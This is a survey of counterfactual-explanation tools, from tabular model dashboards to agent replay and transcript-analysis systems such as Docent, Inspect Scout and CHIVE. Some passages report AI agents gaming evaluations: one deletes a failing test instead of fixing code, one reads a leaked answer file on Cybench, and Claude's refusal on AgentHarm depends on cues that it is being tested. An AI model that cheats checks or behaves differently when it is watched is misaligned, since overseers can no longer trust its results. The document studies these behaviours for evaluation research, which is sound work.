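The arrows that mark a counterfactual are also easy to misread. In ViCE's diabetes example, slightly higher blood pressure and thicker skin would change the model's prediction for a patient to healthy. The paper describes these as changes the patient would need to become healthy, "according to the model", but there is no reason to think they would improve anyone's health.

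DECE offers finer control over single cases in what Cheng and colleagues call the instance view. The user enters a case with sliders and chooses how many counterfactuals to request and how many features each may change. The user can also lock a feature or restrict it to a range. DECE generates candidates with an objective similar to DiCE's, then selects the most strongly changed features and searches again using only those. It then rounds values that must be whole numbers, such as the number of pregnancies, and adjusts any candidate that rounding has made invalid. The results appear as lines across parallel axes, one for each feature, with invalid candidates in grey.

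In one of the paper's scenarios, a model predicts that a master's programme will reject a student. He locks his university's rating and requests 15 counterfactuals. More than half require a score above 320 on the GRE, a graduate admissions test, or above 108 on the TOEFL, an English test. He considers these scores out of reach, so he caps both, locks his grade average and searches again. He settles on raising his GRE score from 310 to 317 and his TOEFL score from 96 to 100, and getting a stronger recommendation letter. The second search takes little effort and lets him use his own view of what is feasible instead of a general distance formula.

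### Testing a rule about a subgroup

The instance view explains one decision. A model developer or doctor who wants to know how the model treats a whole group can use DECE's other main display, the table view. Each row is a subgroup and each column is a feature. Each cell contains two histograms, one of the subgroup's actual values and one of the values in its counterfactuals. Bands between the two show how much the values had to change, and grey bars show the number of cases for which the software found no valid counterfactual. Clicking on a cell opens a compact list of the individual cases.

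An analyst can also use each subgroup to test a hypothesis about the model. For example, an analyst who selects patients under 30 with a body mass index (BMI) under 35 may suspect that the model predicts all such patients to be healthy, whatever their other features. A counterfactual within the subgroup that the model predicts to be diabetic would refute this, even if no such patient appears in the data.

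In early versions of their tool, Cheng and colleagues found that unrestricted counterfactuals overwhelmed users because so many features changed together. They therefore restricted the search to rule support counterfactuals (r-counterfactuals). In the BMI column, for example, BMI can take any value, but every other feature must stay within the subgroup's limits. If every counterfactual in every column falls outside the subgroup, the search has found no counterexample to the rule. If some fall inside, the user can narrow the subgroup to exclude them.

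Darker shading over a feature's range means that the range mixes cases with different predictions, so the rule has exceptions. A small curve below the histograms peaks where a dividing line would best separate the two predictions. The user can drag the edge of the range to the peak and run the search again.

The paper's main scenario follows Emma, a fictional medical student, through this process. She uses a real dataset of 768 women of Pima heritage and a neural network that predicts whether each will develop diabetes within five years. The network is right for 76% of patients in the test data. Emma first hypothesizes that the network classifies patients as healthy if they are under 40 and have a glucose reading below 100.

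The data contain 167 such patients, and the network predicts that all of them are healthy. Emma might have stopped there without counterfactuals, but the dark shading in most columns indicates that the search found some inside the subgroup. In the BMI column, the counterfactuals lie far to the right of the real values, so a much higher BMI would flip many predictions. The curve peaks at a BMI of 35. Emma sees a similar pattern for the diabetes pedigree function, a score for family history. She adds two limits, a BMI below 35 and a pedigree score below 0.6.

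Most columns now contain mainly grey bars, but a few counterfactuals remain in the BMI column. Emma zooms in and finds that all of them have an unusually high number of pregnancies, so she limits pregnancies to six. The remaining counterfactuals have a blood pressure of zero, which is impossible in a living patient and probably stands for a missing measurement, so she requires a blood pressure of at least 40. The subgroup now has 86 patients, all with a healthy prediction, and the search finds no valid counterfactual inside it.

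Emma has learned that her first rule was too broad and which features produce exceptions to it. The narrower rule covers about half as many patients. But she has fitted it to the search results, because each new limit removed the counterexamples from the previous round. The search uses gradient descent, which can miss valid candidates, so it can't rule out counterexamples inside a subgroup. Cheng and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that none is possible if a deliberate search finds none.

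Emma's written conclusion is also broader than the rule she tested. It leaves out the limits on pregnancies and blood pressure, and gives the limit on the pedigree score as 0.8 instead of 0.6. The search had found exceptions among patients this wording includes.

Emma then notices that the candidates in the blood-pressure column tend to have low values. A second model, trained on cleaner data, shows the same pattern. She reads that diabetes can damage the nerves that regulate blood pressure, and concludes that she has learned something about the disease. This conclusion is the weakest step in the scenario. The bars in that column were all grey, which means the pattern came from candidates that had failed to change the prediction. Even a valid counterfactual would have been evidence only about the model, so she would have needed medical data to test the idea about patients.

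### Comparing two subgroups

Two groups can receive almost identical predictions even though one is much closer to being refused. Another DECE scenario shows this with a credit-risk model trained on data about 1,000 people in Germany. A model developer first finds 22 men whose prediction would change from good risk to bad if their gender were changed to female. Most are fairly wealthy and borrowing to buy a car. The developer then creates a subgroup of men with good jobs, above-average savings and modest loans, and a matching subgroup of women.

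The model predicts that all 56 men and 29 of the 30 women are good risks, so comparing predictions alone would show almost no difference. But in the loan-size column of the counterfactuals, only loans above 10,000 marks flip a man's prediction, while some loans below 6,000 marks flip a woman's. The developer sensibly decides to inspect the training data for bias. However, he chose this subgroup because gender seemed especially important there, so the result doesn't show how much gender matters across all applicants.

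AdViCE, which Gomez, Holter and colleagues (2021) created for model developers, makes such comparisons its main function. They criticised both of its predecessors because ViCE could show only one counterfactual at a time, and DECE summarised a subgroup's counterfactuals one feature at a time, which hid combinations of features.

An AdViCE user defines two sets of cases with separate filters. A filter can select cases by feature values, by the model's predicted probability or by whether the prediction was right. AdViCE then shows a column for each feature, with the two sets side by side. Curved arrows show how the counterfactuals move cases from one bin to another, and they are darker where many cases make the same move. Hovering over an arrow highlights every other change in the same counterfactual. The user can also sort the columns, for example by the difference between the two medians,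 which matters in a dataset with more than 20 features.

Gomez and colleagues used AdViCE on the home-equity data. They first compared everyone the model rated good with everyone it rated bad, and sorting brought three features to the front. They then compared correct "good" ratings with mistaken ones. More than half of the correct group had an external risk score between 80 and 82, compared with less than a fifth of the mistaken group. Finally, they saw from the arrows that almost every counterfactual changed the average age of the applicant's accounts. They considered this a flaw in the model because applicants can't quickly improve that feature.

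The arrows support a narrower conclusion because AdViCE uses the same step-by-step search as ViCE, extended to categories, so one influential feature can dominate the results even when other routes exist. Locking that feature would test this, but AdViCE doesn't let users restrict the search while they explore, a shortcoming Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. They also noticed that many counterfactuals for people with bad ratings involved more recent credit inquiries than even people with good ratings had. They couldn't determine whether the model represented good applicants inaccurately or the search had too few limits.

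A better search algorithm would help with both problems. The displays in ViCE and AdViCE can accept counterfactuals from other algorithms, and the tool in *Interactive Visualization of Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2023) works with any generator. A team could therefore keep a familiar display and replace the search algorithm behind it.

### Following paths

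*CFTree* (Cao and Brown, 2025) treats counterfactuals as paths through a tree of possible changes. The tree shows how the alternatives relate to each other, while a list shows only where each edit ends. In the loan example, one branch might begin with a higher income and then divide into a smaller loan and a longer time in employment, so the user could see that both options share a first step. Cao and Brown extended the technique to groups of cases, and therefore to groups of counterfactuals.

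Paths also let an analyst compare counterfactuals by more than distance. *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry* gives an example in which software gradually changes an image of a handwritten 1 until a classifier labels it a 9. The shortest path moves away from a possible 3 after the second step, while two longer paths keep the 3 easier to reach for longer. An applicant might similarly prefer a slower plan that leaves a second option open.

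### Evaluation, records and maintenance

The amount of user testing varies widely among the five tools. The last column of this table lists any feature that records what the analyst tried.

| Tool | Evaluation | Trace of the search |
|---|---|---|
| What-If Tool (2019) | trials during development, two workshops, three case studies | edited copies of cases, if the user makes them |
| ViCE (2020) | one case study by its developers | none described |
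| DECE (2020) | three scenarios by its developers, interviews with three medical students | a list of subgroups, which users can edit |
| AdViCE (2021) | one use case by its developers | none described |
| CFTree (2025) | four users from different fields, with their own data | none mentioned in the abstract |

None of these evaluations is a controlled comparison of people with and without the tool. The What-If Tool has the best evidence of practical value. Four teams and eight individuals at Google used an early version in their daily work for two to three weeks and then gave interviews. The case studies include two real bugs that earlier checks had missed. However, these case studies are success stories and don't show how often people searched and found nothing, or came to believe something false.

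At first, moving a classification threshold in the What-If Tool immediately rearranged all the dots on the screen. Users in the trials found the constant movement confusing, so Wexler and colleagues replaced the dots in that part of the tool with simpler tables and curves.

The three medical students had a 30-minute introduction to DECE and 20 minutes to explore it. Two found it easy to use, while the third misread the lines in the list of cases until she saw more examples. Two thought the table view would suit clinical research better than everyday care and had doubts about patients using the instance view alone. Such interviews can reveal confusing features, but not whether DECE leads people to correct conclusions about a model.

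Of these tools, DECE comes closest to keeping a record of what an analyst has examined. Cheng and colleagues note that its list of subgroups helps users track their exploration. But users can overwrite or delete rows, and the list doesn't count the patterns they looked at. Emma had 32 panels to inspect, from four versions of her rule with eight features each, but she mentions only one rule in her conclusion. With any of these tools, analysts who want to report how many candidates or subgroups they examined should keep their own log.

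Google no longer actively develops the What-If Tool as part of TensorBoard, the dashboard in which it first appeared. It is listed as unsupported on TensorBoard's *Releases* page, and since version 2.12.3 TensorBoard has redirected users to a newer Google program, the Learning Interpretability Tool. The separate notebook version is still available from PyPI, the main Python package repository, but its latest release was in October 2021, according to RepositoryStats. ViCE, DECE and AdViCE are research prototypes. AdViCE's code is still public but may not be maintained. EXTREMUM is an open-source web tool from 2025 with a code repository dated February 2026. Users can train models in it and explore counterfactuals for both tabular data and time series.

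## How do analysts test counterfactuals on language models and agents?

A loan application has a fixed list of features that an analyst can lock, cap or count. Free text has no such list, so the analyst has to decide whether one change means a word, a sentence, or an idea that runs through several paragraphs. A language model's outputs also vary between runs, so a single changed reply is weak evidence that the edit caused the change. Testing is harder still when the model works as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or a command line over many steps to complete a task, because an edit to an early step can alter every step after it.

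### Editing text by hand

Google's Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), later renamed the Learning Interpretability Tool, brought the What-If Tool's hand editing to text. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, describe a browser display in which an analyst can rewrite a sentence, rerun the model and compare the two results side by side. LIT can also generate edits by substituting words from a list, translating a sentence into another language and back to get a paraphrase, or looking for small changes that mislead the model.

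In one demonstration, Tenney and colleagues tested how well a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative handled negation. It correctly labeled all 56 reviews containing "not", but a crude rule that treats "not" as a bad sign might also have done well on them. They therefore edited a negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie". Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive. Keeping "not" but replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive, even though both "not" and "worst" usually go with bad reviews. The classifier took account of what "not" applied to, at least in this sentence.

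Another demonstration compares pronouns across many sentences, so it supports a more general claim. Each sentence mentioned a worker and someone else, such as a technician and a customer, and a model had to work out which of them a pronoun referred to. Tenney and colleagues selected jobs in which fewer than a quarter of workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model was right for 83% of male pronouns but only 37.5% of female ones.

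### Keeping the edits fluent

LIME, a widely used method from 2016, automatically deletes random sets of words from a text, runs the classifier on each altered version and fits a simple formula that weights each word by its effect on the prediction. But deletion can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may react to the broken grammar, which makes the weights unreliable. Asking a language model for a paraphrase restores the grammar but can change vocabulary, syntax and tone at once, so analysts can't tell which change affected the prediction.

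In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) try to produce fluent text while controlling which words change. Their software first draws a mask, which marks some words for replacement. A language model then fills the gaps and must leave every other word unchanged. Each mask produces one new text, so the mask always shows which words changed in that text. When a mask covers several words, a single text can't isolate the effect of each one. The method separates their effects by fitting a formula to the results from 20 texts with different masks.

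Half of these texts use what Mihaila and colleagues call neutral infill, where the language model's replacements are meant to preserve the classifier's label. The other half use boundary infill, where the replacements are meant to flip it. In "The film was terrible", for example, "dreadful" would be a neutral replacement for "terrible" and "great" a boundary one. Language models tend to choose words like "poor" for boundary infill, which read well but don't flip the label, so the boundary instructions forbid synonyms. The software then runs the classifier on every text to get its label, rather than relying on the language model's prediction.

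Mihaila and colleagues evaluated the method by comparing its word weights with the words people had marked as reasons for each label. Their main score is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random ranking would score 0.5.

| Texts | LIME | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.510 | 0.681 |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 0.336 | 0.627 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.598 |

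The improvement is large, although 0.598 is still not far above guessing. Agreement with people is also an imperfect measure, because a classifier can reach the right answer for reasons no person would give, and an accurate explanation would then score badly. The test covered 150 short texts, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly, so it provides little evidence about long prompts or about models that write text instead of labelling it.

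Fluent replacement also changes the question slightly. If replacing "terrible" with "great" flips the label, the analyst learns the effect of that swap, but not what the label would have been if the sentence had contained no opinion.

### Comparing actions instead of words

An agent's output can be hard to compare across situations because the same words may stand for different actions. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, hiding. An analyst might ask what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 means facing the lion.

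The methods from the groups led by Chatzi and Ravfogel model a language model's choice of its next token (a word or fragment of a word) by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. They infer which random numbers could have produced the observed token, then reuse those numbers with the edited input. This always makes the observed token more likely, which gives a strange answer when the edit changes what the token means. If the agent chose "2" to hide from the bear, and "2" means facing the lion in the edited input, the methods raise the probability that the agent faces the lion.

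Pona and colleagues add a variable for the meaning of the action, such as whether it is cautious. They first infer what the observed caution implies about the hidden randomness, then calculate how likely caution is in the new situation, and finally convert that into probabilities for the available options. Suppose the model would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the jungle with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and that options 1 and 3 are cautious. If the second step raises the probability of caution from 50% to 90%, the last step divides that 90% between options 1 and 3 in their original ratio of 3 to 2, so their probabilities become 54% and 36%. The probability of option 2, facing the lion, falls to 10%.

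In one experiment, Pona and colleagues had the older model GPT-2-XL complete 250 short biographies, then altered its internal values so that it would write about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the token-level method and in 4% with their own. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, another small model, they replaced the last word of a prompt and let a language model find the categories of meaning itself. The category changed in 67% of cases with the token-level method and in 41% with theirs.

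These figures partly reflect the design, since a method that carries the profession over from the original text will tend to preserve it. Beckers's objection that token-level methods favour outputs close to the original so applies here at the level of meaning. But analysts who simply resample can still compare actions by meaning, by asking a yes-or-no question about each response.

### Rerunning an agent

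An analyst who edits turn 5 of a 40-turn run can't reuse the remaining 35 turns, because the agent might have acted differently in any of them. The program AgentLens offers four ways to generate new behaviour. Dreadnode's documentation page *Resampling & Replay* lists them from the one that needs the fewest resources to the most thorough.

| Method | What the analyst can change | Do tools run? | What the results show |
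|---|---|---|---|
| Resample one reply | nothing | no | how much the next reply varies |
| Edit and resample | earlier replies, tool results, system prompt | no | how an edit affects the next reply |
| Rerun a session | nothing | yes | how much whole runs vary |
| Replay from a chosen turn | an added prompt | yes | how the run develops from that turn |

If a coding agent deletes a failing test at turn 5 instead of fixing the code, an analyst can resample that reply to see how often the agent makes the same choice. The analyst can then remove a sentence from the system prompt (the standing instructions) and resample to see whether the choice becomes rarer. Thirty new replies take 30 calls to the model. Replaying the rest of the run 30 times takes about 1,080 calls if each run still lasts 40 turns, and doing this from every turn would take 24,600. Resampling the one reply is enough to study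 whether the agent decides to delete the test, but the analyst has to replay the later turns to see whether the agent would have noticed the mistake at turn 6 and restored the file.

To replay from turn 5, AgentLens cuts the transcript at that point and copies the files as they were then. The agent receives the original tool results, writes a new reply and continues with working tools. The copy can't undo anything that happened outside the working folder, such as a message sent over the network. Dreadnode describes the feature as experimental and likely to contain bugs.

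In AgentLens, an analyst can edit a tool result only if no tools will run afterwards, because a replay with working tools allows only an added prompt. AgentLens therefore can't show how a whole run would have developed if a tool had returned something else at turn 5. It also can't edit the private reasoning that some models write before they reply, because Anthropic's servers cryptographically sign this text and reject any altered version. If an analyst deletes an expression of doubt from an earlier reply, the model may still see the same doubt in its reasoning, so the test may understate the effect of removing it.

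In *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz*, Gmeiner, Holstein and Martelaro (2025) present SocraBot, an assistant they built to follow mechanical designers' screens and speech and offer them questions and suggestions. Their counterfactual replay tool plays a video of a past session, which a developer can pause at any point to generate a new message from what had happened so far. The developer can then revise SocraBot's instructions and try again. Using recordings of 15 sessions, they found that SocraBot's suggestions were always about design and never about the software. They fixed this by splitting one long set of instructions into three.

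The designer in the video can't react to the new message, so a replay can't show whether the message would have helped. Gmeiner and colleagues therefore ran live sessions with ten new designers, in which a researcher decided when to generate messages and whether to send them. The method in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) has the same limit. It changes one of a chatbot's earlier replies and then replays the user's remaining messages, although the user might have responded differently to the changed reply.

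### Checking the replay itself

Keeping the earlier steps fixed takes less computation and makes results easier to interpret, because in a full rerun the agent may take a different route for reasons unrelated to the edit. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) gives this as a reason to hold all earlier steps constant and change only what the model sees at one decision. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the idea to agents that search for documents. For each of the ten documents retrieved at each search step, the software deletes that document and replays the run from there. The paper attributes any later difference only to the missing document. That conclusion holds only if the agent always does the same thing with the same input, or if the replays are repeated enough times to average out chance.

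*ReplayRCA* (2026) replaces one action in a failed run and lets the agent continue. As a control, it also runs a placebo, in which the agent's original action goes through the same procedure and the agent continues afresh. If 6 of 10 runs succeed after the replacement and 5 of 10 succeed after the placebo, the original action probably didn't cause the failure. Comparing the replacement runs only with the single failed run would have made the replacement look far more effective.

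The replay must also start from the same state as the original run. Before changing anything, ReplayRCA re-executes every recorded action and checks that each response from the environment matches the original byte for byte. It can do this because its environments are deterministic, which live websites aren't guaranteed to be. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) that researchers should measure and report how accurately they restore the state, and say that several earlier replay methods don't. Small hidden details can matter. In one of their checks, all 24 cases agreed with the live run once they restored the position in a stream of random numbers.

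### Docent: from reading transcripts to changing them

Before testing an edit, an analyst has to find something worth testing, and a single agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce, a non-profit research lab. In March 2025 it released Docent, a system that helps people read transcripts and then intervene in them. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Docent*, describe four functions:

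- **Summaries** list the main steps of a run and any surprising moments, with links to the transcript.
- **Search** takes a question in ordinary language, such as whether the agent did anything irrelevant, and has a language model look for matches in every transcript.
- **Clustering** groups the matches. A large language model proposes categories based on short descriptions of the matches, and a smaller one assigns each description to a category.
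- **Intervention** resumes a run from an earlier point after the user has changed something. Docent saves snapshots of the agent's virtual machine during the run to make this possible.

Only intervention tests a counterfactual. The other functions show what happened and suggest what to try.

Meng and colleagues' main example uses InterCode, a set of beginners' hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-4o attempted 79 tasks five times each, with a solve rate of 68.6%. Meng and colleagues used Docent to cluster the reasons the agent got stuck, and saw that it often called programs that weren't installed. They clustered the missing programs, added 14 software packages and ran the benchmark again, and the solve rate rose to 78%. With 395 attempts in each condition, the difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

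It is less clear whether the packages alone raised the score. The report's introduction attributes the gain to "simply adding those packages", but the detailed list of changes also includes network access. One task required the agent to download a program, which it could do reliably only with internet access. If the agent went from never solving that task to always solving it, that task alone would account for 1.3 of the 9.4 percentage points gained. Some of the new packages also need a connection, such as whois, which looks up who owns an internet address. Separate runs with only the packages and only network access would show how much each contributed and whether they work best together.

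Even after these changes, GPT-4o failed 11 tasks on all five attempts. Four of these tasks were broken. One asked for the owner of an internet address that had changed hands since someone wrote the answer key. Meng and colleagues tried hints and edits on the other seven, and the agent solved five. In one case, the agent had found a file named "hidden" but ignored it until they pointed it out. In another, it kept writing code that relied on variables from earlier steps, which its environment didn't save, and it succeeded after they corrected its code three times.

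These interventions give a good idea of what held the agent back, but they are weaker evidence than the full rerun. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so a single success after a hint could be luck. A fair test would repeat the run with and without the hint.

On Cybench, a harder set of hacking tasks, Docent's search found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved one task by reading the answer in a configuration file left there by mistake. Meng and colleagues made a much narrower edit in this case, removing the answer from the tool's output, and let the agent continue ten times. It failed every time, which is strong evidence that the earlier success depended on the leak.

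The other case comes from AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures whether agents will help with harmful requests. Claude refused to plagiarise a short story after an error message showed a file path beginning "benchmark/harmful_tools/". When Meng and colleagues shortened this to "tools/", Claude no longer refused. The edit removed two clues at once, so Claude may have reacted to the sign that this was a test, to the word "harmful", or to both. Trying "benchmark/tools/" and "harmful_tools/" separately would help distinguish these explanations.

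Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Docent's summaries often contain false positives. They also expected AI systems, guided by humans, to take over the cycle of searching and intervening. Karvonen and colleagues have since given much of that work to an AI agent.

### Analysis plans

By 2026, people were using coding agents to analyse collections of transcripts. A coding agent can misread the data or pick examples that support its conclusion, and the final report may not show the mistake. The agent's log may show it, but only somewhere in hundreds of lines. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (June 2026) presents a way to make each step visible. The coding agent writes a short Python program with two types of step. A query selects, groups or combines data by exact rules, and a reading step uses a language model to judge or summarise what the query returned.

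Transluce searched for cheating in agent runs on SWE-rebench, which tests whether agents can make recent code changes from real software projects. Transluce used a query to select 200 successful runs, then had GPT-5.5 check each one, and found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes. A person could inspect the query, the resulting table and the full instructions to GPT-5.5 before any model read a transcript.

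This is possible because the program describes the work before any of it runs. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that each line adds a step to a graph that records which steps depend on the results of others. Docent executes the graph only when the program requests results or ends. In a typical plan, a query selects 100 transcripts, and a reading step summarises the mistakes in each, which takes 100 model calls. Another query collects the summaries in a single row, and one final call sorts them into categories. If the analyst later changes the wording of the final step, Docent reuses the 100 summaries and reruns only that step. Another person can rerun the same program, or change one judgement to see whether the conclusion still holds.

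Human approval is optional. Users can set their accounts to approve reading steps automatically, and Transluce's sample requests tell the agent to do so. Each step can cite only the material it received directly. In the plan above, the categories cite summaries, so someone who doubts a category has to follow the summaries back to the transcripts. Even a transparent plan can produce wrong results if the model misjudges what it reads.

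### Inspect Scout and the limits of observation

A similar tool, Inspect Scout, comes with more guidance on checking those judgements. The UK AI Security Institute built it with Meridian Labs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for using it. Researchers define a purpose, organise the transcripts, read some of them, choose a precise question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is any automatic method of detecting a pattern, from a keyword search to a language model with detailed instructions.

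In an example from Dubois and colleagues, agents scored unexpectedly low on hacking tasks. The researchers read the transcripts and saw that some agents had refused steps they considered too dangerous. They searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but missed refusals that were worded differently. They then instructed a language model to sort the runs into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At first, the model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the run, so they clarified its role.

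A researcher labelled 400 transcripts by hand, and the scanner gave the same label for 99% of them. After studying the results, Dubois and colleagues widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that called a task unsolvable and gave up. They checked the revised scanner against the same set of labels, although a new set would have given a fairer estimate of its accuracy. The wider definition also blurs the distinction between agents that are unwilling to do a task and agents that are unable to.

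The purpose of a transcript scan determines which errors matter most. When evaluators at the US standards agency NIST searched transcripts for cheating, they began with oversensitive AI reviewers because they could remove false alarms by hand, whereas reviewers that flagged too little might have missed some types of cheating altogether.

Dubois and colleagues warn that exploration alone isn't rigorous evidence, and recommend statistical analysis of the scanner's results. But none of their seven steps involves changing an agent's input and running it again, and neither do the query and reading steps of an analysis plan. So even an accurate scanner applied to thousands of transcripts can show only how often refusals occur and what they occur alongside. If agents refuse more often on tasks they fail, the refusals may cause the failures, or agents may refuse mostly on tasks that are too hard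 for them anyway. To test this, an analyst could rerun the refused tasks with an added statement that the work is authorised, and rerun them unchanged as a control. The difference between the two success rates would show how much the statement helped.

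## What happens when an AI agent does the searching?

An analyst who uses Docent or AgentLens chooses every edit. In CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), the system Karvonen and colleagues used in the randomNum case, an AI agent chooses the edits instead. CHIVE finds odd behaviours in a target model, tries edits to the prompt and writes up what it found.

### Four stages

The first stage is sampling. For the evaluation data, each target model answered the same 4,714 prompts 30 times each. About nine in ten prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the rest came from datasets in which models use tools or follow a system prompt.

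In the second stage, screening, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 reads each prompt with all its responses and rates from 1 to 5 how unexpected the behaviour is. CHIVE keeps behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of the responses. For each one, Opus writes a yes-or-no question to test for it, and CHIVE then fixes the wording. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the question for every response.

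Next, an Opus agent investigates. It edits the prompt, draws 30 new responses, and uses the new behaviour rate to decide what to try next. In the thorough version, it tries 10 to 15 edits and is instructed to test rival explanations as well as its favourite. It then writes a report listing the supported causes, the rejected ones, and the measurements for each.

Finally, a judge reads the experiments and scores from 1 to 10 how well they support the explanation. It checks whether the frozen question measures the behaviour fairly, whether each edit matches its description, and whether the experiments isolate the proposed cause. CHIVE averages five scores and keeps investigations with an average of at least 8. The judge is also Opus 4.6. It starts afresh and did not come up with the explanation, but it may well overlook the same alternatives as the agent.

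An investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the Anthropic models: $0.20 for screening, $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for the judge. This excludes the cost of running the target model, which Karvonen and colleagues ran on their own servers. They think a single judge's score would probably be enough, which would remove most of the judge's cost.

### The randomNum investigation in full

Renaming both parameters nearly eliminated Gemma's mistake, but that edit alone doesn't show whether one name or both caused it, or whether the rest of the script contributed. The agent's other edits address these questions.

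| Edit | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed, to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Both renamed, to "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Both renamed, to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Both renamed, to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
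| Model asked to look for bugs | 43% |

Changing either name removes most of the mistakes, so the two names mislead the model mainly when they appear together. Renaming them "upper" and "lower" preserves much of the effect, which suggests that any names that sound like limits will cause some mistakes. The surrounding script has no visible effect.

The agent's report is less convincing about the last row. It lists as "refuted" the idea that the model avoids pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful, because the mistake still appeared in 43% of responses. But asking for bugs clearly helped, perhaps because the model then read the code more carefully. It lowered the rate by 44 points, about half as much as renaming did. The frozen question is also flawed because it counts a response that never mentions the range as free of the mistake, so part of any improvement could come from responses that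 leave the range out.

Karvonen and colleagues expect problems like these. They describe the agent's explanations as often compelling but probably wrong or incomplete in many cases. They rely on the measured outcomes of the edits and don't use the explanations as the correct answers in any evaluation.

### From 4,433 claims to 1,294

To turn an investigation into test questions, another model selects at most two edits that revealed a cause and at most two that counted against a plausible one. Each becomes a claim that the edit would change the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. CHIVE labels the claim true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15, and discards anything in between. An edit that eliminates a behaviour found in 40% of responses therefore can't produce a true claim, because the rate falls by only 40 points.

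The 1,408 investigations of Gemma-3-27B produced 4,433 claims, which then went through three filters.

| Step | Claims left |
|---|---|
| All claims | 4,433 |
| Concrete cause, with equal numbers of true and false claims | 1,637 |
| Effect reproduced by a second agent | 1,433 |
| Edit changes only one thing | 1,294 |

In the first filter, a model rates how concrete the proposed cause is and rejects vague associations, such as a finding that certain elements in a short story tend to go with a certain character name. In the second, an agent receives a description of the edit, writes its own version and runs it. About one claim in eight failed this test, either because the effect depended on the exact wording or because the original result was partly luck. The third filter removes edits that changed several things at once, which sometimes happens by accident in a long prompt.

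The claims left after filtering are cleaner than the originals but less typical. A story's protagonist may change from Sarah to Anna after trivial changes to the prompt, and CHIVE excludes such cases by design because nobody could be expected to predict them. Stronger models also produced fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. The same prompts gave only 1,076 usable claims for Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model than Gemma. CHIVE's results therefore describe the part of a model's behaviour that has a clear explanation. However, Karvonen and colleagues repeated their two main experiments on the unfiltered claims and reached the same conclusions.

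### Judging an explanation by the predictions it allows

Nobody can run every edit, so it would be useful to know in advance which ones matter. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested explanations for counterfactual simulatability, the extent to which an explanation lets someone predict the system's output on related inputs. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, regardless of whether it is accurate about birds.

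Chen and colleagues measure the precision and generality of explanations. Precision is the share of the reader's predictions that match the model's real answers. Generality is how varied the inputs covered by the explanation are, calculated as one minus their average similarity. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it covers a wider range of questions.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions. Precision didn't correlate with how factually correct and coherent people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not raise their precision.

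Researchers often replace the human reader with a language model, because a test needs thousands of predictions. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on factual questions about as well as people agreed with each other. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, using test cases chosen so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A model that always gave the correct label would therefore score 0.5. With no explanation and no examples, the models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, apparently because they tended to make the same errors as the classifier. Explanations raised the scores only a little, so a high score is weak evidence that an explanation helps unless the same model does worse without it.

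### Reading the model's activations

Karvonen and colleagues used that comparison to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen word. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into separate features, each with a short label. All three had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model and asked an AI agent to find it. Members of the team had helped create the first two tools, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

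A predictor agent saw the transcript and one claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline it saw nothing else. In the other conditions it could also consult one tool up to five times. The score is the AUROC, the chance that the agent gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results for the 1,294 Gemma claims:

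| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
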